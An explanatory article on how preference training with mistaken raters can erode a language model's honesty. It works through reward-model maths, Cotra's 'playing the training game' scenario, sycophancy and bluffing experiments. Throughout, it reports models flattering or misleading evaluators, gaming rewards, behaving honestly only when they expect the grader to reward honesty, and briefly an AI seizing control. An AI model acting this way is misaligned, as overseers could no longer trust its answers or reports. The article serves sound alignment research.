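# Honesty erosion when preference training is applied to an already honest model

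## Preference training, honesty and rater error

Honesty erosion is a decline, caused by training, in how often a language model says what it believes. Suppose a model already gives its real opinion when asked. Its developers then train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better, and some of those people hold false beliefs. When a judge is wrong, they rate the honest answer below the false one, so training pushes the model away from honesty. There is disagreement about whether this would change a real model and what kind of model would result.

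### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an objective mismatch at this stage, because the model has learned the statistics of language while its users want their questions answered. The model also learns falsehoods from the text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. Developers want the model to know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers.

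Preference training is the usual remedy. Developers train the model further on human judgements of which answers are better, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and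 an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained the language model to give answers that scored well.

The contractors were the raters, the people whose judgements supply the training signal. A rater may or may not be the user in the conversation, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the people who judge a finished model may differ from those who rated it in training. Raters can also give other forms of feedback, such as numerical scores and written critiques (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

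Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a question x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the scores fix the odds of each choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The probability that A is chosen is e raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each answer's score. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores, each answer is chosen half the time. A one-point lead gives A about 73% of the choices, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training the reward model searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

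This formula has no term for truth. If raters pick a false answer over a true one in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting score for the false answer is one point higher, and a reward model that learns this gap is working as designed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

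The language model then trains on the following objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. The first term is the average score of π's answers. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of π₀ and is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on the kinds of answers it has seen, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a third, that the reference model is a strong baseline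 that encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour.

In the thought experiment the reference model is the honest one, so the KL penalty holds the model near its honest starting point while the reward, on some questions, pulls it away. The balance between the two depends on β. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in the final stage, because strong optimisation turns a small gap in score into a large shift in probability. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from the same comparison formula and penalised objective.

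Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, optimizes this objective without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly, raising the probability of the answer raters chose relative to the one they rejected, with the reference model again as the anchor.

### Honesty and truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for the statements AI systems make, gives the standard definitions. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still state falsehoods if some of its beliefs are false.

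In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans distinguishes honesty from truthfulness with a flat-Earth example. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. A system that holds the same belief but says the Earth is round to do well on science quizzes is truthful but not honest, and an examiner with an answer key would give it full marks.

A system that never says anything passes both tests, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. For the thought experiment, it helps to define honesty as asserting what one believes as well as not asserting what one disbelieves. By this definition, a model that turned vague whenever its view was likely to be unpopular would have become less honest, even if it never said anything false.

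Researchers often use the term "honesty" more loosely than this. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions that include accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and self-knowledge. Under such a broad definition, a model that learned more facts but also became more likely to misreport them could keep the same score.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, added two indirect yes-or-no questions, and took a consistent answer as its belief. A separate prompt then put the model in a situation, such as writing a press release, where a false statement would serve some purpose. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, even if it was true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing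 power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before. The pressure to lie came from a prompt rather than from training, so the result doesn't measure honesty erosion. It does show that knowledge and honesty can move in opposite directions, and that a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard, partly because honesty has a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and a falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. This loophole also complicates the thought experiment. If a model repeats its raters' mistakes after training, it may be saying things it believes are false, or training may have changed its beliefs. Only the first is honesty erosion, and a rater reading the answers could not tell which had happened.

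### Whether a language model believes anything

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs to report. Evans and colleagues thought it was unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to GPT-3. Evans asks whether a model knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no".

One approach is to treat belief as whatever best predicts behaviour, a view philosophers call interpretationism. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this view into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some about how likely the key fact was and others about a decision that should depend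 on it, such as whether to test the patient. They then checked whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Simply asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. Belief also shifted within a single session. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities on a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. So whether to attribute a belief to the model or to a particular run of it is partly a matter of convenience.

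Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*. They pressed models to give up claims as basic as that the Earth is round or that 2 + 2 = 4, using general scepticism and appeals to friendship but no counter-evidence, and found conversations in which the models gave in. Newer models held out longer. The method finds ways to make models give in but does not estimate how common they are. A model that ends by affirming a flat Earth may also have either stopped believing that the Earth is round or only stopped reporting that belief.

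Examining a model's internal activity does not settle the matter either. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to pick out statements the model treats as true, but probes sometimes disagree with what the model says. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that many of these disagreements arose because the probe was better calibrated on questions where the model was unsure, not because the model was lying. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that accuracy and coherence are not enough to identify an internal state as a belief. It proposes also checking whether the model uses the state and whether the state works the same way across subjects.

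Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only through a speaker's intentions, and that language models lack intentions of the right kind. On their view, a model asserts nothing, so it can be neither honest nor dishonest. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more moderate position. They argue that belief is an undemanding kind of mental state, which we may ascribe to a model based on its behaviour until there is reason not to, but that ascribing consciousness calls for far more caution.

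The thought experiment needs only an undemanding notion of belief: some state of the model that guides its answers across many tasks and can differ from what it tells a rater. Smolin and Wilder's results make it plausible that strong models have such a guiding state, and the MASK results suggest that it can differ from what a model tells a rater. A sceptic about belief can still follow the argument by reading "believes" as "answers consistently when nothing is at stake".

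### The already honest model

Preference training here starts with a model that already reports what it believes. The model may be ignorant or mistaken about many things, and if it thinks the Earth is flat, it says so. When asked, it always gives its view or says that it has none, and it never asserts something it disbelieves.

No existing system is known to be completely honest. None of the models that Ren and colleagues report results for was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the test cases. The already honest model is a useful idealisation because, if a model is completely honest at the outset, any later shortfall in honesty must come from the training.

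Preference training can improve a model that isn't already honest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of these gains in truthfulness may come from the written demonstrations. Still, a raw text predictor repeats popular errors that many raters would catch, so training on their judgements can correct many mistakes. When an honest model knows more than its raters, the same training may teach it to give wrong answers to questions on which they disagree with it.

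### How raters go wrong

The simplest case is a rater's false belief. A rater who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will mark down an answer that denies it. Evans expected that models might come to produce falsehoods "that most humans approve of", such as popular misconceptions and comforting lies. Comforting lies are a slightly different failure, because the rater may half know the truth and still prefer the kinder answer.

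Raters can also make mistakes without holding a false belief beforehand. A rater with only a few minutes to judge long technical answers may miss a faulty step in one and choose it because it reads better. Sometimes more time would not help, because the deciding fact is in a document that only the model has read or in the later consequences of a plan. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer who has to judge the true claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs when nothing in their experience supports it.

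Raters also respond to things other than content. When a prompt states an opinion, they may find an answer that agrees with it more pleasant to read than one that objects. Sokol and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that RLHF-trained models tend to side with a user's stated position, and name raters' preference for agreeable answers as the likely cause. Confidence can also mislead raters. An honest model adds a caveat when it is unsure, and a rater who mistakes confidence for competence will prefer an answer without one.

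In a plain comparison, the training data contain only the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. They do not include the reason for the choice, so reward model training treats a preference based on a misconception the same as one based on expert knowledge.

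## The argument, premise by premise

The thought experiment puts an honest model through an ordinary round of preference training. The argument that its honesty will erode has four premises:

1. On some questions, the model knows better than the rater.
2. On those questions, the rater scores a false answer above the honest one.
3. The model can tell, at least roughly, when this is so.
4. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

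If all four premises are true, training pushes the model away from honesty on those questions. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because even sincere, careful raters who are told to reward the truth will reward what they believe is true.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model's training text contained both the popular claim that it is and many corrections, and the model learned that the wall is not visible. Most of the raters grew up with the popular claim and never checked it, so the model is more accurate than they are on this question (premise 1).

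The model writes several answers. Nearly all deny that the wall is visible, but one says it is. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they pick the false one 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the false answer one point higher (premise 2).

The model learned the correction from text that also showed that many people believe the opposite, so it can predict that a typical rater will probably be wrong here (premise 3).

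The training algorithm then raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer (premise 4). The model becomes a little more likely to say that the wall is visible, though it has learned nothing new about the Moon. If the update also strengthens whatever in the model recognises popular myths, its answers about other myths will shift too.

How fast this happens depends on the algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out the size of the push for GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For a choice between an honest and a dishonest verdict, their result is:

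expected push towards honesty = (n − 1) · h · (1 − h) · (μ_H − μ_D)

Here n is the number of sampled answers, h is the probability that the model gives the honest verdict, and μ_H and μ_D are the average rewards for the honest and dishonest verdicts. In the Great Wall example the last factor is −1, so the push is away from honesty. But h · (1 − h) is 0.25 for a model that is honest half the time and about 0.01 for one that is honest 99% of the time, so the push on the more honest model is about 25 times weaker. If each prompt gets a group of eight samples, only about 8% of the more honest model's groups would contain a false answer.

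At h = 1 the push is zero, because a model that never gives the false answer is never rewarded for it. Under this algorithm, a perfectly honest model would therefore stay honest unless training on other questions shifted its answer. In practice, the argument applies only if the model sometimes gives the false answer or the training data include false answers from another source, as a DPO dataset might.

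### What the premises require

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can know more than the person questioning it. The AI may have information the person lacks, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when his telescope showed him Neptune, a planet other astronomers had only inferred. Or both may have the same data, but only the AI can interpret it. For instance, a drone and its operator might receive the same laser scans of a building, but the operator sees only a meaningless cloud of points.

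The penalty on honesty requires only that the model and the rater disagree. If the model is wrong and the rater is right, the honest answer still scores lower, and a model that learns to give the true answer while believing it is false has become less honest. Most people would welcome that change, so the argument is mainly about questions where the model is right.

Premise 2 requires the rater to score the false answer higher than the honest one after reading both. A rater's ignorance doesn't guarantee this. Someone with no opinion about the Great Wall may take an honest answer on trust, and someone with a false opinion may change their mind after reading a good explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training AI on people's aspirations instead of their flaws, claims that users list honesty among the properties they most value in AI, but that their reactions in the moment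 often reward the opposite. If so, premise 2 can hold even for raters who want honest answers.

A short calculation gives "roughly" in premise 3 a meaning. Suppose the model suspects that a rater is mistaken and considers giving the false answer. If its suspicion is correct, it gains g points. If not, the rater notices the falsehood and it loses c points. Let a be the probability that the suspicion is correct. The false answer pays on average when

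a · g > (1 − a) · c, which is the same as a > c / (g + c)

If raters reward a falsehood they agree with as heavily as they punish one they notice, the model gains from telling falsehoods only if it is right more than half the time about which ones they will agree with. If the punishment is three times the reward, it needs to be right more than 75% of the time. Raters' random mistakes don't help it reach either threshold, because it can't predict them.

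Premise 4 is close to a description of what training does, but it doesn't specify the size of the effect. "More likely" could mean a shift from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 99%.

### Cotra's Alex

Ajeya Cotra lays out the argument in detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate people working at computers. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with human judgement supplying much of the reward. One task is answering questions, for which Alex earns reward when its evaluators believe it has answered truthfully and loses reward when they believe it has not.

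Cotra assumes that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures in order to see where ordinary training would lead, not because she thinks the assumption is correct. She also expects Alex to understand its own training very well, and compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's political biases affect how they grade essays. That expectation is a strong version of premise 3.

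Cotra's main example is a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. Suppose this Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun, or that species evolve by natural selection. It would probably earn more reward by lying about the discovery, or at least softening it, than by reporting it plainly. She then imagines other trainers, including plantation owners in the American South before the Civil War and people who deny climate change. She would be very surprised if the people who decide Alex's feedback had no comparable errors.

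A modern reader can see the Church's mistake immediately, but Cotra points out in an appendix that having the Church's brightest scholars supply the reward would not have helped. Magma's evaluators are in the same position with whatever mistakes are common in their own time.

Alex could try to explain itself, and Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a dispute with little effort. In policy, economics and parts of biology, readers can more easily keep their prior opinions despite the evidence. Evaluators can also be wrong about what counts as a good argument, as when the medieval Church treated scripture as the final authority. If she is right, premise 2 will hold more often in some subjects than in others.

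Cotra calls the alternative to honesty "playing the training game". A model that does this makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and disregards their intentions whenever these conflict with reward. It could do so without telling outright lies, for example by flattering an evaluator or presenting itself as more hardworking than it is. Her essay later argues that such a model would eventually try to take control from humans, but the claim about honesty doesn't depend on that conclusion.

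She then argues that honesty can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would score higher. If there are even a few such situations, the highest-scoring strategy is to play the training game and watch for them.

A tie in reward would not favour honesty either. In a related theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that no method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when feedback during training is always correct. An agent that predicts the evaluation's outcome can earn the same reward as one that reports its beliefs.

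### Whether one case is enough

Cotra's claim is correct as a claim about which strategy scores highest. When the rater prefers the honest answer, an honest model and a model that plays the training game give the same answer and earn the same score. The model that plays the training game therefore scores higher overall if there is even one question on which the rater prefers a dishonest answer.

This assumes that the game-player never misjudges a rater. If it sometimes does, then how often raters are wrong matters a great deal. Suppose raters are mistaken on 1 question in 1,000, and the model spots every such case but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other questions. In 1,000 questions it will have one correct suspicion and about ten incorrect ones, so its suspicions will be right about 9% of the time, and it would score better by ignoring them and staying honest. If raters are mistaken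 on 1 question in 10, the same model's suspicions are right about 92% of the time, and it would score better by acting on them. More capable models should raise fewer false alarms, so the rarity of rater errors should do less to keep them honest.

How often a false answer scores higher also affects how many examples the model has to learn from. If a false answer gains one point on 1 question in 1,000, even a model that lies on exactly those questions averages only 0.001 points per question more than an honest model. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, that rate would have meant about 31 of the 31,000 prompts.

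In the LessWrong comments on *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, one reader argued that the pressure would be very weak, because a model that had already learned reliable ways of doing what people want would rarely do better by pursuing reward directly. Cotra replied that in basically every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright, for example by covering up small flaws in its work. The reader found this fairly convincing but still wondered whether reward would replace the model's other motives or only be added to them.

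Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a case. Raters may rarely hold a flatly false belief about a question, but most tasks give a model chances to shade its answer. Cotra also told another reader that better safety efforts would narrow the reward gap between honest and dishonest strategies, and that other techniques might then lead training to favor honesty. So she does not think a single case determines what kind of model training produces.

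Bottman and Oblomkov tested the effect of such rewards in training. In one task, a small language model judged whether a program was correct. It could report a bug and give an input that exposed it, which earned a reward r if an automatic checker confirmed the bug. Or it could call the program correct, which earned a reward b without any check. The model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct, and this always earned b. If p is the share of bug reports that the checker accepts, the honest verdict earns more on average than the bluff when p · r is greater than b.

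They trained models on either side of this threshold in seven conditions, which also included a logic task and school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold ended in bluffing, although the checker had the same blind spot throughout. In six of the seven conditions, honesty collapsed in runs that started far enough below the threshold. The blind spot alone was therefore not enough to make the models bluff, because the honest verdict also had to receive less reward.

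The correct programs in the training set also affected honesty. In runs just above the threshold, honesty first fell, almost to zero on the programming task, and then recovered. It fell because training rewarded the model for calling correct programs correct, which made it more likely to call buggy ones correct too. In the one run that used only buggy programs, honesty rose from the start. However, the checker's blind spot covered every buggy program, so these experiments do not show how rare a human rater's errors would have to be to have no effect on training.

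### Why the argument starts from the best case

We can use an already honest model to test a training signal, just as a teacher can use a perfect paper to test an answer key. If the model loses points for saying what it believes, the fault is in the training signal, and using a better model will not help.

A critic also cannot blame the model's earlier training, since the model was still honest when that training ended. The best case is also an objection to the suggestion that developers should make a model honest first and then use preference training to make it helpful. If the four premises hold, the preference training would undo some of the earlier honesty training.

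Cotra reasons similarly about a benevolent Alex. If, early in training, Alex developed a real goal of helping people, acting on it straightforwardly would still earn less than the maximum reward, so training would keep pushing Alex to drop the goal or at least stop acting on it. Alex might also keep the goal and play the training game anyway. Its behaviour during training would then be indistinguishable from that of a model with quite different goals that played the game equally well. Either way, Alex's evaluators would no longer get straightforwardly honest answers.

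Considering the best case can show where a fault lies without showing how large it is. An answer key with one error in 500 would also fail the teacher's test, but most teachers would correct that answer and keep using the key. Developers can't correct the raters' judgments as easily, because they may share the raters' mistakes.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion, that honesty is not the highest-scoring policy, needs only premises 1 and 2. A policy is any rule that assigns answers to questions, so "be honest except about the Great Wall" is a policy, and it outscores complete honesty if most raters believe the myth. This is true whether or not a model could discover the rule. Cotra means only this kind of claim when she writes that Alex is "incentivized" to play the training game. She explains in a footnote that playing the game would earn more reward than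 other patterns of behaviour, and that whether training would find this pattern is a separate question.

The stronger conclusion, that training will move an honest model away from honesty, also needs premise 3, so that the model can recognise the relevant cases among new questions, and a strong form of premise 4. The reward for false answers has to outweigh the KL penalty, and those answers have to appear in training often enough for the algorithm to reinforce them. Cotra expects this to happen. In the LessWrong discussion she called it implausible that a straightforwardly honest policy would survive training, and in an appendix she rejects several arguments that training naturally favours honest strategies.

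Bottman and Oblomkov provide some support. In one version of their logic task, they fitted a probe to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. After the model's honesty had collapsed, the probe could still recover the correct answer. The model had kept the information but stopped reporting it, which looks more like honesty erosion than a change of belief.

The four premises do not establish the strongest conclusion, that the trained model will be generally dishonest, because they concern only questions on which raters are mistaken. A model could learn to repeat a few dozen popular myths and still report its beliefs about everything else. The stronger conclusion requires a further premise, that training teaches a general habit of saying what evaluators will approve of rather than a list of exceptions. Cotra's larger argument depends on something like this. She thinks white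 lies and slanted answers during training would do limited harm in themselves, since employees and advertisers behave this way all the time, but she worries that the strategy behind them could carry over to situations where much more is at stake.

Some recent evidence points to a habit of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) from the lineage of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers varied what each checkpoint believed about its grader, then gave it two tasks in which it had a reason to be dishonest. One tempted it to break a promise while writing code, and the other threatened it with bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whatever it believed. The late one broke its promise in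 only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the opposite. In the regulatory task, its behaviour also depended on what it believed about the grader.

The late checkpoint's honesty had become conditional, so a model like it could do well on an honesty test just because it detected that the test rewarded honesty. Such a model would be as hard to rely on as one that lied most of the time. The two checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they had received, not in how often their raters were wrong, so comparing them cannot show that rater error caused the change.

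## Which rater mistakes penalise honesty

Rater errors can make a model less honest when they form a pattern it can learn. Raters who prefer a false answer because they believe a myth create such a pattern, but raters who choose one by clicking the wrong button do not.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors, which no feature of the question or the answers predicts, shrink the reward for honesty but eliminate it only when raters choose wrongly half the time. Suppose all the raters know that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, but haste or tiredness makes them pick the wrong answer 20% of the time. The honest answer then wins 80% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other, so the honest answer leads by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. The lead would be 2.94 points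 at a 5% error rate and 0.41 at 40%.

A systematic error recurs in a predictable direction. If most raters believe a myth and the false answer wins 70% of comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, because a larger sample averages out random slips but only measures the effect of a shared misconception more precisely.

Most groups of raters make both kinds of error. Let m be the share of raters who believe the myth, and e the chance that any rater slips and picks the answer they think is wrong. Then

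P(rater picks the false answer) = m · (1 − e) + (1 − m) · e

As long as e is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when m is, so slips never decide which answer wins. If 30% of raters believe a myth, the reward for honesty is smaller but still positive, whereas if 60% believe it, the reward favours the false answer.

These figures apply when each question has many ratings. If a single rater judges each question and is wrong 20% of the time, the false answer wins on one question in five. A majority vote of three such raters would still be wrong about one time in ten. A reward model could memorise these cases, but they follow no pattern that it could apply to new questions.

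Whether an error is predictable also depends on the information in the model's input. Raters may make most of their mistakes at the end of a long shift, but the model cannot exploit this if neither the question nor the answers reveal the time of day.

### Yudkowsky's point 20

The classic statement about systematic error is point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's 2025 version is a revision of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns a distorted description of what people want. An accurate description of what people want would fail to predict the cases where they rate the wrong thing highly, so the ratings are best explained by a description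 of the raters' psychology that includes their errors. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill its operators.

Honesty erosion doesn't depend on that last step, but it does depend on the errors having a short description. A short rule, such as "most raters believe the popular myths about space", covers questions that no rater has judged yet, as premise 3 requires. Yudkowsky also attributes the problem to the environment rather than the optimiser. A better training algorithm would only fit the errors more closely.

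He next argues that training corrects a system's wrong beliefs, because they make its predictions fail, but doesn't correct a goal that fits the training signal and differs from what the designers wanted. Preference training could therefore change what a model says without changing what it knows.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team responded to the list. One mostly agreed with point 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. Another accepted the literal claim but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. Smarter oversight would address premise 3, since raters would still make mistakes but the model would be worse at finding them. Plain ratings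 from people who know less than the model do not provide such oversight.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a LessWrong dialogue, argues that a reward model with seemingly small, predictable errors can still be unsafe, because ratings can be nearly right in most situations and far off in others. It argues that an approximation is safe only if it is roughly right everywhere, and that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests data that are slightly wrong everywhere. In one of its examples, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the visitor's memory of it. Similarly, raters could reward honesty on almost every question and still punish it heavily on a few, and developers could learn little about those few from the raters' average accuracy.

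The dialogue also describes how such errors can get worse during training. Raters punish the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so accidental misrepresentation can develop into more sophisticated deception.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The sign of the reward gap gives the direction of the push on honesty. How far the model moves also depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. For a single question, the training objective is

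Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers y. To find the best π, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

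β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so the objective is highest there. With only two answers, Z also cancels when we take their odds:

new odds of the false answer = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If an almost honest model says 2% of the time that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the odds of that false answer are 2 to 98. If 70% of raters prefer the false answer, the reward gap is ln(7/3). At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the false answer's share rises to about 4.5%. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and the share becomes 38%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is nearly 4,800 and the share is 99%. The false answer becomes more common than the true one when β falls below about 0.22.

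| Raters | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer the false answer | 4.5% | 38% | 99% |
| Choose at random | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Know the truth, slip 20% of the time | 0.5% | 0.008% | 0.000002% |

Each entry is the false answer's share after training. Before training, it was 2%. Raters who know the truth make the model more honest even though they are wrong in 20% of comparisons. If they were wrong in 40%, the false answer's share would still fall to 0.4% at β = 0.25.

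When raters cannot tell which of two technical answers is correct and choose at random, training leaves the model unchanged. But a small bias can make it less honest. If the false answer sounds slightly more confident and wins 55% of comparisons, its share of the model's answers rises from 2% to about 13% at β = 0.1.

This calculation assumes Premise 3, because it treats the model as able to change its answer to this question without changing any other. Suppose instead that 70% of raters prefer the false answer on one question in ten, and that on the other nine they know the truth but choose the false answer by mistake 20% of the time. If the model could not tell these questions apart, it would have to give false answers at the same rate on all of them. The average reward gap would then favour honesty by about 1.16 points, and at β = 0.25 the share of false answers would fall to 0.02% on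 every question. If the model could recognise the questions where most raters prefer the false answer, its share of false answers on those questions would rise to 38%. The raters make the same mistakes in both cases, but the mistakes penalise honesty only when the model can predict them.

The example makes three other simplifications. It allows only two answers, although a model can be honest in many ways and a good explanation might persuade raters who would reject a blunt denial. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, while real training stops after a limited number of steps. It also ignores spillover between questions, which could make the model more or less honest. For example, rewards for debunking myths that raters do recognise might make the model more honest about the Great Wall as well. As with GRPO, a false answer that had zero probability before training would still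 have zero probability afterwards.

### When training increases agreement with a false belief

Users often state a view along with their question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimal policy to work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief in the prompt. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. Their result is

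change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and measures whether A and exp(r/β) tend to be high together. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections. Let p be the starting probability of agreeing, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and corrections. The change is then

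p · (1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

For the Great Wall example at β = 1, this gives an increase of about 2.5 percentage points, which matches the rise from 2% to 4.5%.

A rater bias matters for honesty only if it changes how answers that agree with a false belief are rated relative to answers that correct it. If raters overrate long answers, training will make answers longer, but it will increase agreement with false beliefs only if agreeing answers tend to be longer than corrections. If a rater is equally harsh on every answer, the harshness has no effect because it cancels out when answers are compared.

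Shapira and colleagues observe that when a model is confident whatever the user says, p · (1 − p) is close to zero, and they say this effectively eliminates the effect. That is true for a given penalty if p is small enough, but a low starting rate doesn't protect the model enough when the penalty is weak. In the Great Wall example, p · (1 − p) is only about 0.02, yet at β = 0.1 the rate of the false answer still rises to 99%.

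With a strong KL penalty, training makes the model agree more if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. With a weaker penalty, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten explains the matter so well that it scores 3. Corrections then average 0.3, and at β = 2 training makes the model agree more. At β = 1 it makes the model agree less, because lowering β increases the weight on the few excellent corrections faster than the weight on agreeing answers. A weaker penalty can therefore help honesty if some honest answers are persuasive enough, but it can harm honesty if a few flattering answers score exceptionally high.

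The reward gap comes only from raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average these over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the average reward gap. They prove that even if the fit is inexact, the gap still favours agreement when the average log-odds are large enough compared with the model's errors.

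Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without earning more reward on average, because the formula averages log-odds rather than wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so blatantly wrong that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections earn more reward on average. Raters who mildly prefer agreement can therefore still protect honesty if they reject the worst falsehoods consistently enough.

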